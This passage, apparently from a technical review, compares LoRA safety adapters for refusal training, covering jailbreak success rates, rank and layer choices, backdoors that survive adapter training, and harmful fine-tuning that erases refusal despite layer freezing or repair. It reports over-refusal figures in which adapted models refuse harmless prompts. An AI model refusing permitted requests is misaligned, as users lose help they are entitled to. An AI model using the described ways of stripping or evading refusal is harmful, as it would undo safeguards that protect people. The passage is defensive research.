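| Training | WildJailbreak attack success | MATH-500 accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 40.05% | 71.2% | 70.43% |
| Adapter, refusals only | 7.80% | 70.2% | 69.47% |
| Full fine-tuning, refusals only | 0.05% | 60.4% | 67.22% |
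| Full fine-tuning, refusals and ordinary data | 16.25% | 61.4% | 68.84% |
| Adapter, preferences | 29.40% | 71.6% | 70.20% |
| Full fine-tuning, preferences | 15.95% | 66.4% | 69.98% |

The refusal adapter lowered mathematics and knowledge scores by about one point each, while full fine-tuning on the same data lowered the mathematics score by almost eleven. But the adapter was much less safe, with an attack success rate of 7.80%. About one jailbreak in 13 still worked, compared with one in 2,000 after full fine-tuning, so an attacker who can try 50 prompts would very likely find one that works.

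Mixing in ordinary data, the usual way to protect a model's abilities, did worse than the adapter on all three measures. Mou and colleagues found that when they adjusted the mixture, gains in ability tended to come with losses in safety. Adapters also have a practical advantage because they avoid the many runs needed to find a good mixture.

Safety gains varied among the other models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the adapter cut attack success from 18.30% to 0.45%, close to the 0.05% reached with full fine-tuning. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the least safe of the three at the start, the adapter cut attack success from 56.70% to 7.15%, but MMLU accuracy fell by more than three points. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, attack success fell from 29.55% to 6.10%, and the mathematics score fell by nearly four points.

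Full fine-tuning on refusals alone cut the Llama model's MMLU accuracy from 54.48% to 9.34%, but some of that drop is over-refusal rather than lost ability, as with the programming questions. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and a score of 9% means that the model mostly wasn't choosing an option at all. When Mou and colleagues read the outputs of such models, they found frequent refusals of harmless instructions. Their comparison gives no over-refusal rate for the adapters, although the adapters' small change in MMLU accuracy rules out refusal on anything like that scale.

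Preference training produced much weaker adapters. It lowered WildJailbreak attack success by 27% to 41% of its starting value, depending on the model, compared with 79% to 98% for supervised training on refusals. It generally preserved other abilities well, and Mou and colleagues measured smaller changes to the weights, so these adapters may have learned less. A longer run or a higher learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

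### How much the rank matters

Mou and colleagues found that rank had only a slight effect. Very high ranks reduced the safety gain, and very low ranks damaged other abilities somewhat more. Rank 16 gave the best result on the 14-billion-parameter model.

This is close to the opposite of Xue and Mirzasoleiman's result, where rank 1 was enough for a model of the same size, and of their theory, in which excess rank damages ability. One possible explanation is that Mou and colleagues fixed α at 16, so the scaling multiplier fell from 4 at rank 4 to 0.8 at rank 20, and the higher-rank adapters may have learned more slowly. Another is that recognising 15 types of jailbreak takes more directions than recognising a plain harmful request. Both explanations are guesses, because neither study varied the rank and the multiplier separately.

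High ranks can work. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) used rank 128 on all the linear layers of Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B, which gave the adapters about 5% as many parameters as the models. Trained with the paper's own safety method, these adapters came within about 0.6 percentage points of full fine-tuning on both attack success and accuracy. The method might have needed a far lower rank, but the result shows that an adapter with a rank well above the theoretical estimates doesn't have to ruin a model.

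### Whether adapters avoid the original weights

To explain why adapters did so little damage, Mou and colleagues compared each original weight matrix with its update. They took the eight input directions that each responds to most strongly and computed the cosine similarity of every pair, with one direction from the original matrix and one from the update. The highest similarity was usually below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They concluded that an adapter puts safety in a subspace nearly at right angles to the one that the model's other abilities use.

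The measurement is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, and the highest of 64 such values is around 0.04, so a similarity below 0.1 is not far from what unrelated directions would give. The measurement also covers only the strongest eight of the thousands of directions the matrix responds to, and an update can avoid those eight while interfering with many others.

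Xue and Mirzasoleiman made similar measurements on their 14-billion-parameter model. Adapters overlapped less with the original weights than full fine-tuning did, but sometimes only slightly. To remove the overlap from a trained rank-4 adapter, they deleted everything that lay along the 64 strongest input or output directions of the original matrix. This made the model less safe, and they had to scale up the rest of the adapter to compensate, by as much as 25% in some versions. The edited adapter then did better than the unedited one on AIME and GPQA, slightly better on one programming test and slightly worse on the other. The drop in safety after the deletion suggests that refusal is not entirely separate from the model's main directions.

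Mou and colleagues also compared the activations of the original and adapted models on 400 harmless and jailbreak prompts. The adapter changed activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. This supports the more modest claim that the adapter is selective, as a good safety adapter should be, whether or not its directions are separate from everything else. Adapters trained on 4,000 finance or programming examples also reduced general ability more than the safety adapter did, so the safety adapter's small loss wasn't just due to the small size of the update.

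### Training in rounds

Developers keep discovering new jailbreaks, so a safety adapter may need updating. Mou and colleagues simulated this by dividing the 15 jailbreak types into three groups and training on one group after another.

| WildJailbreak attack success | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.05% | 18.30% |
| After round 1 | 32.55% | 10.80% |
| After round 2 | 21.70% | 5.75% |
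| After round 3 | 14.55% | 1.50% |
| All the data at once | 7.80% | 0.45% |

Each round made both models safer, and after the third, MMLU accuracy was within a point of its starting value. But the final models let through two to three times as many jailbreaks as models trained on all the data at once. A developer who has kept the old data should therefore probably retrain from scratch now and then, which takes little compute for an adapter.

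Mou and colleagues compared these adapters with full fine-tuning on preferences, which left attack success at 21.35% for Qwen and 8.65% for Llama, and lowered Llama's MMLU score by almost ten points. The adapters were trained on refusals and the fully fine-tuned models on preferences, so the difference may come from the training objective as much as from the adapter. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas real attackers would adapt to each new version.

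### Why the recipe failed on a smaller model

Instruction tuning alone can't explain why Xue and Mirzasoleiman's recipe failed on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, because Mou and colleagues' adapters worked on instruction-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute the failure to their theory's prediction that instruction following suffers more damage than reasoning.

Model size is the most obvious alternative. A smaller model has shorter activation vectors and probably a cruder representation of what makes a request harmful, which would make it harder for an adapter to separate harmful from harmless requests. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports results for Ouro-1.4B, which passes its input through the same layers up to four times. With three passes, three differently trained refusal adapters each made it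 refuse 97.7% of harmful prompts, but also between 20.5% and 26.4% of harmless ones. So an adapter can teach a model of this size to refuse harmful requests, but the model also refuses some harmless ones. If the same happened in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, its scores on ordinary tasks would fall even if its abilities were intact.

The training data may have contributed. DirectRefusal uses a fixed line of thought, which suits a model that writes out its reasoning but is an odd fit for one that answers directly. SafeEdit-Train has varied replies from GPT-4. The two groups also used different learning rates (0.00005 and 0.00001) and tested different abilities. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used three short language-understanding tests, and a model that refused too readily would do badly on them.

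These are all conjectures. To decide between them, someone would need to train a 1.5-billion and a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family on both datasets and test the results for over-refusal. Until then, developers working with models below about 2 billion parameters should expect problems, particularly over-refusal.

### Refusals copied from a safer model

The quality of the refusals can matter more than the rank. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer the behaviour of OpenAI's o1-mini to three smaller models. They trained rank-16 adapters for two epochs on o1-mini's replies to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages. They then tested the models on MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, to which o1-mini itself gave harmful answers only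 3.1% of the time.

The adapters made all three models less safe:

| Model | Before | All of o1-mini's replies | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The rise for Llama was not statistically significant, but the other two rises persisted across repeated runs. Full fine-tuning raised Gemma's rate to 19.8%, nearly as much as the adapter did, so low rank was not the main cause. Changing the learning rate or the number of epochs didn't produce a net gain in safety.

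The last column of the table suggests that the training data contributed to the loss of safety. About a third of o1-mini's replies were not refusals but what Zhang and colleagues call boundary examples, which are careful, partly helpful answers to prompts about sensitive history, for instance, or role-play. Such an answer can be safe and still teach a smaller model that engaging with this kind of prompt is fine, without teaching it where o1-mini would have stopped. When the researchers trained only on simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been before training. Gemma still became less safe, so boundary examples can't be the whole explanation.

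Filtering the replies didn't reduce the safety tax. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 70.4% to 62.6% after training on all the replies and to 61.5% after training on simple refusals only. Mou and colleagues' models lost far less ability with a seventh of the examples and a learning rate one-twentieth as high, though the models and tests were different.

### An adapter that over-refuses

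*Safin-1* (2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests an ordinary safety adapter as a baseline for its own method, which stores safety in learned memory states that the model can read at each token. The researchers trained both the memory states and a rank-8 adapter on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses and 915 harmless requests with helpful ones, using the same number of updates for each.

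| Model and safety training | Average jailbreak success | Harmless prompts refused | AIME 2025 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, none added | 6.65% | 8.6% | 63.59% |
| 4B, rank-8 adapter | 5.33% | 13.6% | 60.42% |
| 4B, memory states | 3.84% | 9.0% | 60.99% |
| 35B, none added | 5.89% | 17.6% | 80.10% |
| 35B, rank-8 adapter | 3.04% | 27.6% | 72.61% |
| 35B, memory states | 2.81% | 19.6% | 74.21% |

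On the larger model, the adapter prevented about three harmful answers per hundred jailbreaks and added ten refusals per hundred harmless prompts. On the smaller model, it prevented barely one and added five. Both models already had some safety training, so the adapter had little room to improve them. Over-refusal rose even though almost half of the training requests were harmless. Those requests may have been too easy, since ordinary questions don't teach a model much about harmless requests that look harmful.

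The loss of 7.5 points on AIME 2025 also shows that an adapter can damage a strong model's reasoning. This doesn't fit well with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory that complex reasoning should tolerate a few extra ranks. But the researchers tried only one rank and one peak learning rate, 0.0003, which was six times Xue and Mirzasoleiman's. A lower learning rate might have done less damage. This comparison therefore doesn't show that rank 8 is too high, or that adapters in general over-refuse this much.

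### What an adapter leaves in place

Because an adapter changes so little, unwanted behaviour in the base model can survive it. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) tested whether further training on clean data removes backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA text classifiers that always gave the attacker's chosen label when the trigger was present.

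After training with an ordinary adapter of rank 8 or 16, the trigger still worked between 84% and 100% of the time in all 18 combinations of model, task and trigger. Full fine-tuning, which makes a larger update, did better in most cases, bringing the rate as low as 9%, but on one of the three tasks the trigger still worked at least 98% of the time.

Luong and Chen argue that the adapter's weakness matters more than its low rank. In their analysis of a single matrix, the correct label is certain to win over the attacker's when the multiplier s (which is α/r in ordinary LoRA) satisfies

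s > (ρ_bd/ρ_eff) × (σ_pre/σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the original weights and of BA. The term ρ_bd measures how strongly the backdoor pushes towards the attacker's label. The term ρ_eff measures how strongly the adapter pushes towards the correct label, minus any change the trigger causes in the adapter's own output. ρ_eff must be positive. Suppose, for example, that ρ_bd and ρ_eff are equal and σ_pre is 50 times σ_Δ. The multiplier then has to exceed 50, but a rank-8 adapter with α at 16 has a multiplier of 2.

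Increasing the multiplier alone eventually suppressed the backdoor in the paper's LLaMA test, but very large values also reduced ordinary accuracy. The paper's remedy, RoRA, therefore also changes the training. It randomly drops about 10% of the original weights during training, so that the adapter has to learn more of the task, and penalises overlap between the adapter and the main directions of the original weights. After training, it scales up the adapter in the top three layers until its largest singular value matches that of the original matrix.

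RoRA cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 2.3% in one LLaMA test and from 99.7% to 7.5% in one BERT test, with little change in ordinary accuracy. It was less reliable on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, where one of the triggers still worked 60% of the time on BERT and 75% on RoBERTa. The comparison with ordinary adapters and full fine-tuning somewhat favours RoRA, because its scores are the best of several runs, while theirs come from an earlier paper.

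These models are text classifiers, so the figures don't apply directly to refusal in a chat model, but the mechanism probably does. If an adapter preserves a model's abilities by leaving its strongest directions unchanged, it will also preserve a planted behaviour that uses those directions. A developer who doesn't trust the origin of a base model should not rely on a safety adapter to remove planted behaviour.

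### What to try first

Published settings vary a good deal. Besides the studies above, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing over-refusal, gives its settings for safety training on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Study | Rank | α | Multiplier α/r | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | 1 | 16 | 16 | 0.00005 |
| Mou and colleagues (usual rank) | 8 | 16 | 2 | 0.00001 |
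| *Discern Truth from Falsehood* | 8 | 32 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| *Safin-1* | 8 | 32 | 4 | 0.0003 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 | 32 | 2 | 0.0002 |

The two studies with the lowest learning rates did the least damage to other abilities. This is a reason to start with a low rate, though five studies with different models and data can't establish a rule. For a model with 7 billion parameters or more, a reasonable first experiment is six short runs comparing ranks 1, 8 and 16 at learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00005, with α at 16 and up to ten epochs per run. If two ranks do equally well, the lower one is better because it gives a smaller file and, if the theory is right, less risk to other abilities.

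Preparing the training data deserves more effort than choosing the rank. One to four thousand harmful requests with clear refusals are enough to start, and some should be jailbreaks if the model will face them. The harmless examples should include requests that look harmful. If the replies to harmful requests are copied from another model, any that aren't refusals should be removed before training.

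Having the model state a reason may also help. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares adapters with full fine-tuning for classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. When the models gave only a verdict, adapters scored 55.7 on WildJailbreak and full fine-tuning scored 57.7. When they also gave a reason, both improved and the gap disappeared, with scores of 69.0 and 68.7. The adapters also wrongly flagged far fewer harmless prompts, 29% instead of 66%, although these rates varied by about 15 points between runs. Stating a reason is worth trying when training an adapter to refuse, but the benefit may not carry over because classifying a prompt is a different task from refusing it.

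The clearest sign that the rank is too low is that the training loss levels off above the loss a higher rank reaches with its own well-chosen learning rate. The adapter will then fail even on requests it was trained on. Another sign is that training on a new type of jailbreak makes the model worse at refusing the old types, and a higher rank fixes this. If the model refuses its training requests but not new ones, it more likely needs more varied data.

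The rank is probably too high if a model with a lower-rank adapter refuses new harmful requests just as often and loses less of its other abilities. Over-refusal is a less useful sign, because even a rank-1 adapter can push a model towards refusing everything. If the model refuses harmless requests at every rank, the developer should first check the harmless examples and the learning rate. If harmful answers increase at every rank, as they did with o1-mini's replies, the developer should check the refusals used for training.

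## Choosing which layers and matrices to adapt

Besides the rank, a developer has to choose which of the model's matrices to adapt. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has 48 layers with seven large matrices each, for a total of 336. Adapting fewer of them makes the adapter file smaller and leaves more of the model unchanged, but it also gives the adapter fewer ways to affect refusal.

### What the matrices and layers do

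Four of the seven matrices belong to the attention module. The query and key matrices determine how strongly each earlier token affects the current one, and the value and output matrices determine what information passes between them. The other three, the up, gate and down projections, belong to the feed-forward network, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). The gate projection produces a vector that scales the up projection's output, and the down projection compresses the result.

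Early layers mostly represent words and short phrases. Middle layers represent more abstract properties, such as the topic of a request or whether it is harmful, and late layers prepare the next word. The change is gradual and happens at different depths in different models.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of pairs of prompts across the layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt became less similar with depth much faster than pairs of the same kind did, and the gap widened fastest in layers 12 to 22 of 32. In two-dimensional plots of the activations, harmful prompts lay apart from harmless ones that look harmful at layer 13, but the two groups increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. An adapter in an early layer may therefore receive little information about harm, and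 one in a late layer may receive it in a less distinct form. The plots are only suggestive, since groups that overlap in two dimensions can still be separate in the other 4,094.

### Feed-forward or attention matrices

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested rank-1 adapters on the 14-billion-parameter model, applying them either to the feed-forward matrices alone or to the attention matrices as well. The balance between safety and reasoning was similar, so adding the attention matrices brought no clear benefit. They didn't try the attention matrices alone, which might also have worked.

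Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from a safety-trained version of a reasoning model into the original model. They tested the result on 100 harmful prompts that only the safety-trained version had refused. Copying all the feed-forward weights produced 61 refusals, and copying all the attention weights produced 8. Smaller tests on a pair of Llama models showed the same pattern.

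Part of this gap may reflect size, because feed-forward matrices hold about four times as many weights as attention matrices in Llama-3.1-8B. The attention weights also seem to matter in combination with the others, since at least 31 of the 100 prompts were refused by neither the model with copied attention weights nor the one with copied feed-forward weights. The model with copied feed-forward weights also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the model with copied attention weights.

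Feed-forward adapters can also store more per parameter than attention adapters. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, Tan and colleagues measured 3.06 bits per parameter for a feed-forward adapter and 2.03 for an attention adapter of nearly the same size. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, they measured 2.27 for the feed-forward adapter and 0.53 for the attention adapter, although the attention adapter was sensitive to the learning rate and might have done better with other settings. They suggest that an update to a feed-forward matrix changes a token's vector directly, while an update to an attention matrix works through averages over earlier tokens. Storage is unlikely to limit a safety adapter, but a more direct effect on each token could make refusal easier to train.

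Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried rank-1 adapters on one feed-forward projection at a time. Adapting only the up projection often worked as well as adapting all three, and worked better on the two programming tests. The gate projection did worse than the up projection, and the down projection did noticeably worse.

The three adapters had the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the difference. It may arise because a rank-1 update to the down projection always shifts the layer's output along the same direction, while an update to the up projection can shift it in varying directions. But an update to the gate projection can do this too, so this would not explain why the gate adapter did worse. The comparison used one model and one learning rate, and the ranking might change with either.

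### Early, middle or late layers

Xue and Mirzasoleiman next put rank-1 adapters on the up projections of only 16 layers of the same 48-layer model, comparing layers 5–20, 17–32 and 25–40. Adapting the middle group worked as well as adapting all 48 layers on AIME and GPQA, and only slightly worse on programming. The early and late groups gave a noticeably worse balance of safety and reasoning.

The middle and late groups both include layers 25–32, so the middle group's advantage must come from adapting layers 17–24 rather than 33–40.

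Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison with rank-16 adapters on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless ones that look harmful, using a method meant to reduce over-refusal. The method finds the ten main directions of the training signal from the harmful requests and removes them from the signal for the harmless requests that look harmful. It also trains the model to keep its activations for these two groups separate.

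| Layers adapted | Harmless prompts answered (OR-Bench-Hard) | Harmless prompts answered (OKTest) | Harmful prompts answered safely (JailbreakBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 76.0% | 96% |
| 1–11 | 61.9% | 90.0% | 96% |
| 12–22 | 77.0% | 97.0% | 96% |
| 23–32 | 56.0% | 81.3% | 97% |
| All 32 | 77.0% | 97.3% | 97% |

Adapting the middle layers reduced over-refusal about as much as adapting all 32 layers, with a third of the parameters. Safety hardly varied, but the model already answered 96% of the harmful prompts safely before this training. The experiment is therefore good evidence about where to teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but it provides little evidence about where to install refusal in an unsafe model.

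Zong and colleagues' copying experiments give weaker support for the middle layers than the paper's title suggests. They divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers and searched for the best order in which to copy them. In all six searches, the first choice was layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) out of 28 or 32 layers. But in two searches this block tied with others on refusals, and in one of those two no block produced any refusals. Copying only layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals on the 100 harmful prompts, compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23. When they copied both kinds of weights for five consecutive layers, the first, middle and last five layers each produced 8 refusals.

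They also found that copying more layers doesn't always help. Refusals rose to 64 as they added blocks one at a time, then fell to 61 when they added the last one. An adapter may not have this problem, because training adjusts all its parts together.

For a first experiment, a developer could adapt the up projections, or all three feed-forward matrices, in roughly the middle third of the layers, and compare the result with an adapter on every layer. The range can be chosen without any training by using Chen and colleagues' measurement of similarity between prompts, which gave layers 13 to 26 for Llama-2-13B-Chat and 15 to 23 for Gemma-7B. Comparing with an adapter on every layer matters most when the adapter has to resist jailbreaks, because these studies compared layers on plain harmful requests.

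### Restoring safety with a few layers

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeReAct, a method presented at NeurIPS in 2025 that uses adapters to restore refusal in models made less safe by training for reasoning or medicine. Its premise is that such training suppresses refusal without deleting it. When the researchers removed weights that were important for reasoning but not for safe answers, two reasoning models gave far fewer harmful answers. Removing a fifth of the weights at random had no such effect.

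SafeReAct uses the weakened model's activations as training targets. The researchers gave this model harmful prompts, each with a reminder to avoid harmful content, and recorded its activations at every fifth layer. They then trained rank-16 adapters to bring the full model's activations on the same prompts, without the reminder, close to the recorded ones. Another part of the training objective kept activations on reasoning problems close to their original values. The method needs no written refusals, and training took 300 steps on one GPU.

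| Model | Harmful answers, JailbreakBench | Harmful answers, XSTest | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 33% → 0% | 8% → 2% | 81% → 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45% → 1% | 27% → 5% | 83% → 81% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43% → 0% | 19% → 4% | 78% → 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 23% → 0% | 8% → 2% | 85% → 84% |

On a medical model, harmful answers fell from 66% to 6%, while accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 77% to 74%. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose by at most two percentage points in the four models tested for this. The JailbreakBench results may slightly overstate the improvement, because Li and colleagues used the same benchmark to decide how many weights to remove. The improvement on XSTest, which is the fairer test, is still large.

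The study doesn't compare different sets of layers, so it is less clear how much the choice of layers contributed. Li and colleagues did test circuit breakers, an older method that pushes activations on harmful prompts away from their usual values, with the same adapter settings and layers. This cut harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 33% to 2% on the Llama model, but on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they rose from 45% to 47%. So adapting a few layers is enough with a good training objective but doesn't make up for a poor one.

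### Freezing the layers where refusal recovers

If refusal depends on particular layers, a company that lets customers fine-tune its models might try to protect refusal by freezing those layers. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six safety-trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, from four families. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples cut refusals from more than 90% of harmful prompts to 6% or less.

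The researchers looked for the depth at which they could undo the damage. They ran the original and damaged models side by side on the same text, replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with the original's, both for the prompt and for every new token, and checked whether the damaged model refused. In Llama-3.1-8B, doing this at layer 12 restored at most 5% of refusals, but at layer 15 it restored 77% to 91%. Every model had a fairly sharp transition like this, between 47% and 81% of the way through its layers. As a check, they inserted activations from a harmless prompt into the damaged Llama model, and it refused at most 10% of the time.

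The damaged models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. A simple classifier trained on the original model's activations still tended to score harmful prompts higher after the attack. But it did nearly as well on models that had never had safety training, so this representation probably comes from general training on text. The attack seems to have broken the connection between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

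Lee and colleagues then froze every layer up to the transition and repeated the harmful fine-tuning on the layers above. These are the results with 100 harmful examples, as ranges over three runs:

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusals before attack | Refusals after, with freezing | Harmful answers after, without freezing | Harmful answers after, with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
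| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

Refusal collapsed in all six models. Freezing made the answers less harmful overall. About 30% were neither explicit refusals nor harmful, compared with 7% without freezing. Most of that 30% were fluent replies with a legal or ethical warning. But harmful answers were still common in every model, and in Llama-3.1-8B freezing barely reduced them.

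The damage had moved to the layers that could still change. In Llama-3.1-8B, the transition shifted from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. This makes sense if refusal has to pass through all the later layers to reach the output. In a separate test on the undamaged models, removing the refusal direction at the final layer alone eliminated refusal. Protecting refusal therefore requires protecting every layer it passes through, even though it can be installed at a single convenient place.

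Freezing more layers didn't reliably preserve refusals. With only one layer left to train, refusal still ended at 13% or less in four of the models. The two OLMo models kept 66–73% and 90–96% of refusals, though a customer could probably teach a model little by training a single layer. Lee and colleagues also tested SPPFT, a published defence that freezes a band of middle layers, on four other models. Refusal fell from above 92% to between 0% and 19%, about the same as when they froze the same number of layers elsewhere. SPPFT may have looked more effective before because its developers evaluated it on ordinary instructions and backdoors.

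### When freezing helps

Freezing layers works better against smaller amounts of harmful data. After training on five harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 91–96% of harmful prompts when its lower 18 layers were frozen, compared with 0–5% without freezing. With the top 18 layers frozen instead, it refused only 16–24%, so the position mattered. Freezing the lower layers still protected refusals at ten examples, but that protection had collapsed by 25.

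At 25 examples, freezing kept refusal at 95–98% in OLMo-2-7B, 33–60% in Qwen2.5-14B and 21–52% in Tulu-3-8B. Results for the other two models were inconclusive because freezing other layers worked nearly as well in Yi-1.5-9B, and the smallest attacks on OLMo-2-13B failed even without freezing.

A customer's data might contain a few harmful examples by accident. Lee and colleagues simulated this by training Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, most of them ordinary. When 5% were harmful, freezing kept refusal at 74–92%, versus 0–10% without it, and the model still learned most of the ordinary task. Even with freezing, refusal fell to 8–14% when 15% of the examples were harmful, and to 4% or less when 35% were.

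Because the total was always 100 examples, these results don't show whether the share of harmful examples matters or their number. If the number matters, a customer with 10,000 examples could exceed the safe limit with a share far below 5%. Freezing is therefore a reasonable precaution against a few stray harmful examples, but not against someone who chooses how many to include.

### Removing the strongest part of the update

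Lee and colleagues also tried to repair models after harmful fine-tuning. The defender has the original weights and subtracts them from the damaged weights to get the update. The repair splits the update to each matrix into rank-1 pieces and removes the two with the largest singular values.

This worked well on four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) after short fine-tuning that changed only attention matrices. Refusal rates returned to 76–100%, while removing two random directions never raised them above 26%. Three of the repaired models were also tested for over-refusal, and they refused fewer than 1% of harmless prompts on average.

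The repair was much weaker after ordinary changes to the training, which the researchers tested on Llama-3.1-8B. When fine-tuning also changed the feed-forward matrices, the repair recovered about 74% of the original refusal rate instead of 99%. With those matrices included, longer training made things worse:

| Passes through the harmful data | Refusals after repair |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 79% |
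| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 8 | 34% |

The update became more concentrated as training continued, with its two strongest pieces holding 50% of its squared size after one pass and 60% after eight. But the update also grew so much that, going by the averages, the part left after the repair was about three times as large after eight passes as after one. Removing a fixed number of directions may therefore be enough for a small update but not for a large one of the same shape.

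An attacker who knew of the repair defeated it completely, leaving refusal at 0%.

The repair can also remove what a customer wanted the model to learn. In nine runs that mixed harmful and ordinary examples, Lee and colleagues removed only as many directions as it took to restore refusal. The models kept 98% of their improvement in predicting reference answers, but only 28% of their improvement in how closely their own answers matched the references.

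### Five checks for a defence based on location

Lee and colleagues propose five checks for anyone who finds where a behaviour sits in a model and wants to build a defence on it:

1. **Test it against an attacker who knows how it works.** Freezing and the two-direction repair both looked promising, and in both cases refusal fell to zero against such an attacker.
2. **Report the range in which it works.** In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing held at five harmful examples and failed well before a hundred.
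3. **Test harmless prompts too.** Another attempted repair, which strengthened the refusal direction, restored refusal to 98% in one model but made it refuse 66% of plainly harmless prompts.
4. **Compare it with a simpler change of the same size.** One defence kept only the part of an update that lay along the directions in which safety training had changed the weights. Against attackers who adapted to the two-direction repair, shrinking the whole update by the same amount worked equally well.
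5. **Give the defender a way to notice when it fails.** Lee and colleagues built a detector from the singular values of 75 harmless fine-tuning runs. It flagged only 3 of the 14 cases in which the two-direction repair had failed.

A company that offers fine-tuning can still freeze the lower layers as an easy precaution, but it should measure refusal and over-refusal after every run. Freezing doesn't help once the weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can train any layer.

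## Measuring how reliable the refusals are

The claim that an adapter refuses reliably can be tested once it specifies a kind of prompt, a failure rate and a level of confidence. For example, a developer might claim with 95% confidence that the model gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of plain harmful requests. The developer then needs enough suitable prompts to support that failure rate and a sound way to score the answers.

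### What to test

Refusal can hold on one kind of prompt and fail on another, so each kind needs its own test set.

| What to measure | Test set | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | SORRY-Bench | 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories of risk |
| Unseen jailbreaks | WildJailbreak | 2,000 harmful requests worded as jailbreaks |
| Other languages | MultiJail | 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages |
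| Long conversations | Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks | 537 conversations in which human testers obtained harmful answers |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | OR-Bench | 80,000 prompts in ten categories, with a smaller hard subset |
| Ordinary ability | IFEval | Instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit |

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, chose SORRY-Bench because it combines and extends ten earlier sets. The sizes of WildJailbreak and OR-Bench come from *Safety for Whom?* (2026) and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026). Jailbreaks only count as unseen if the adapter's training data contain nothing from the same source. People wrote the recorded conversations against other models, and the replayed user messages can't change in response to the adapted model's answers.

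*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models and found the older over-refusal sets close to saturated, which is a reason to use OR-Bench's hard subset. To measure ability, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) used IFEval in *CSULoRA* because tests of open-ended replies and summaries hardly separated their fine-tuned models from the originals. A developer should also test the model on the tasks it will be used for.

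In HarmBench, another common source of harmful requests, 100 of the 398 usable prompts ask for copyrighted text, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026). Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that models complied with 46% of such requests and often switched between complying and refusing across attempts. Copyright results should therefore be reported separately, or they may hide a change in how the model handles more dangerous requests.

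### How the scorer changes the result

Phrase matching just checks whether an answer contains a stock refusal, while a judging model reads the request and the answer and gives a verdict. A harm score rates the answer, and a threshold turns the rating into a verdict. StrongREJECT's version is

score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. An answer rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625, which is a failure if the threshold is 0.5.

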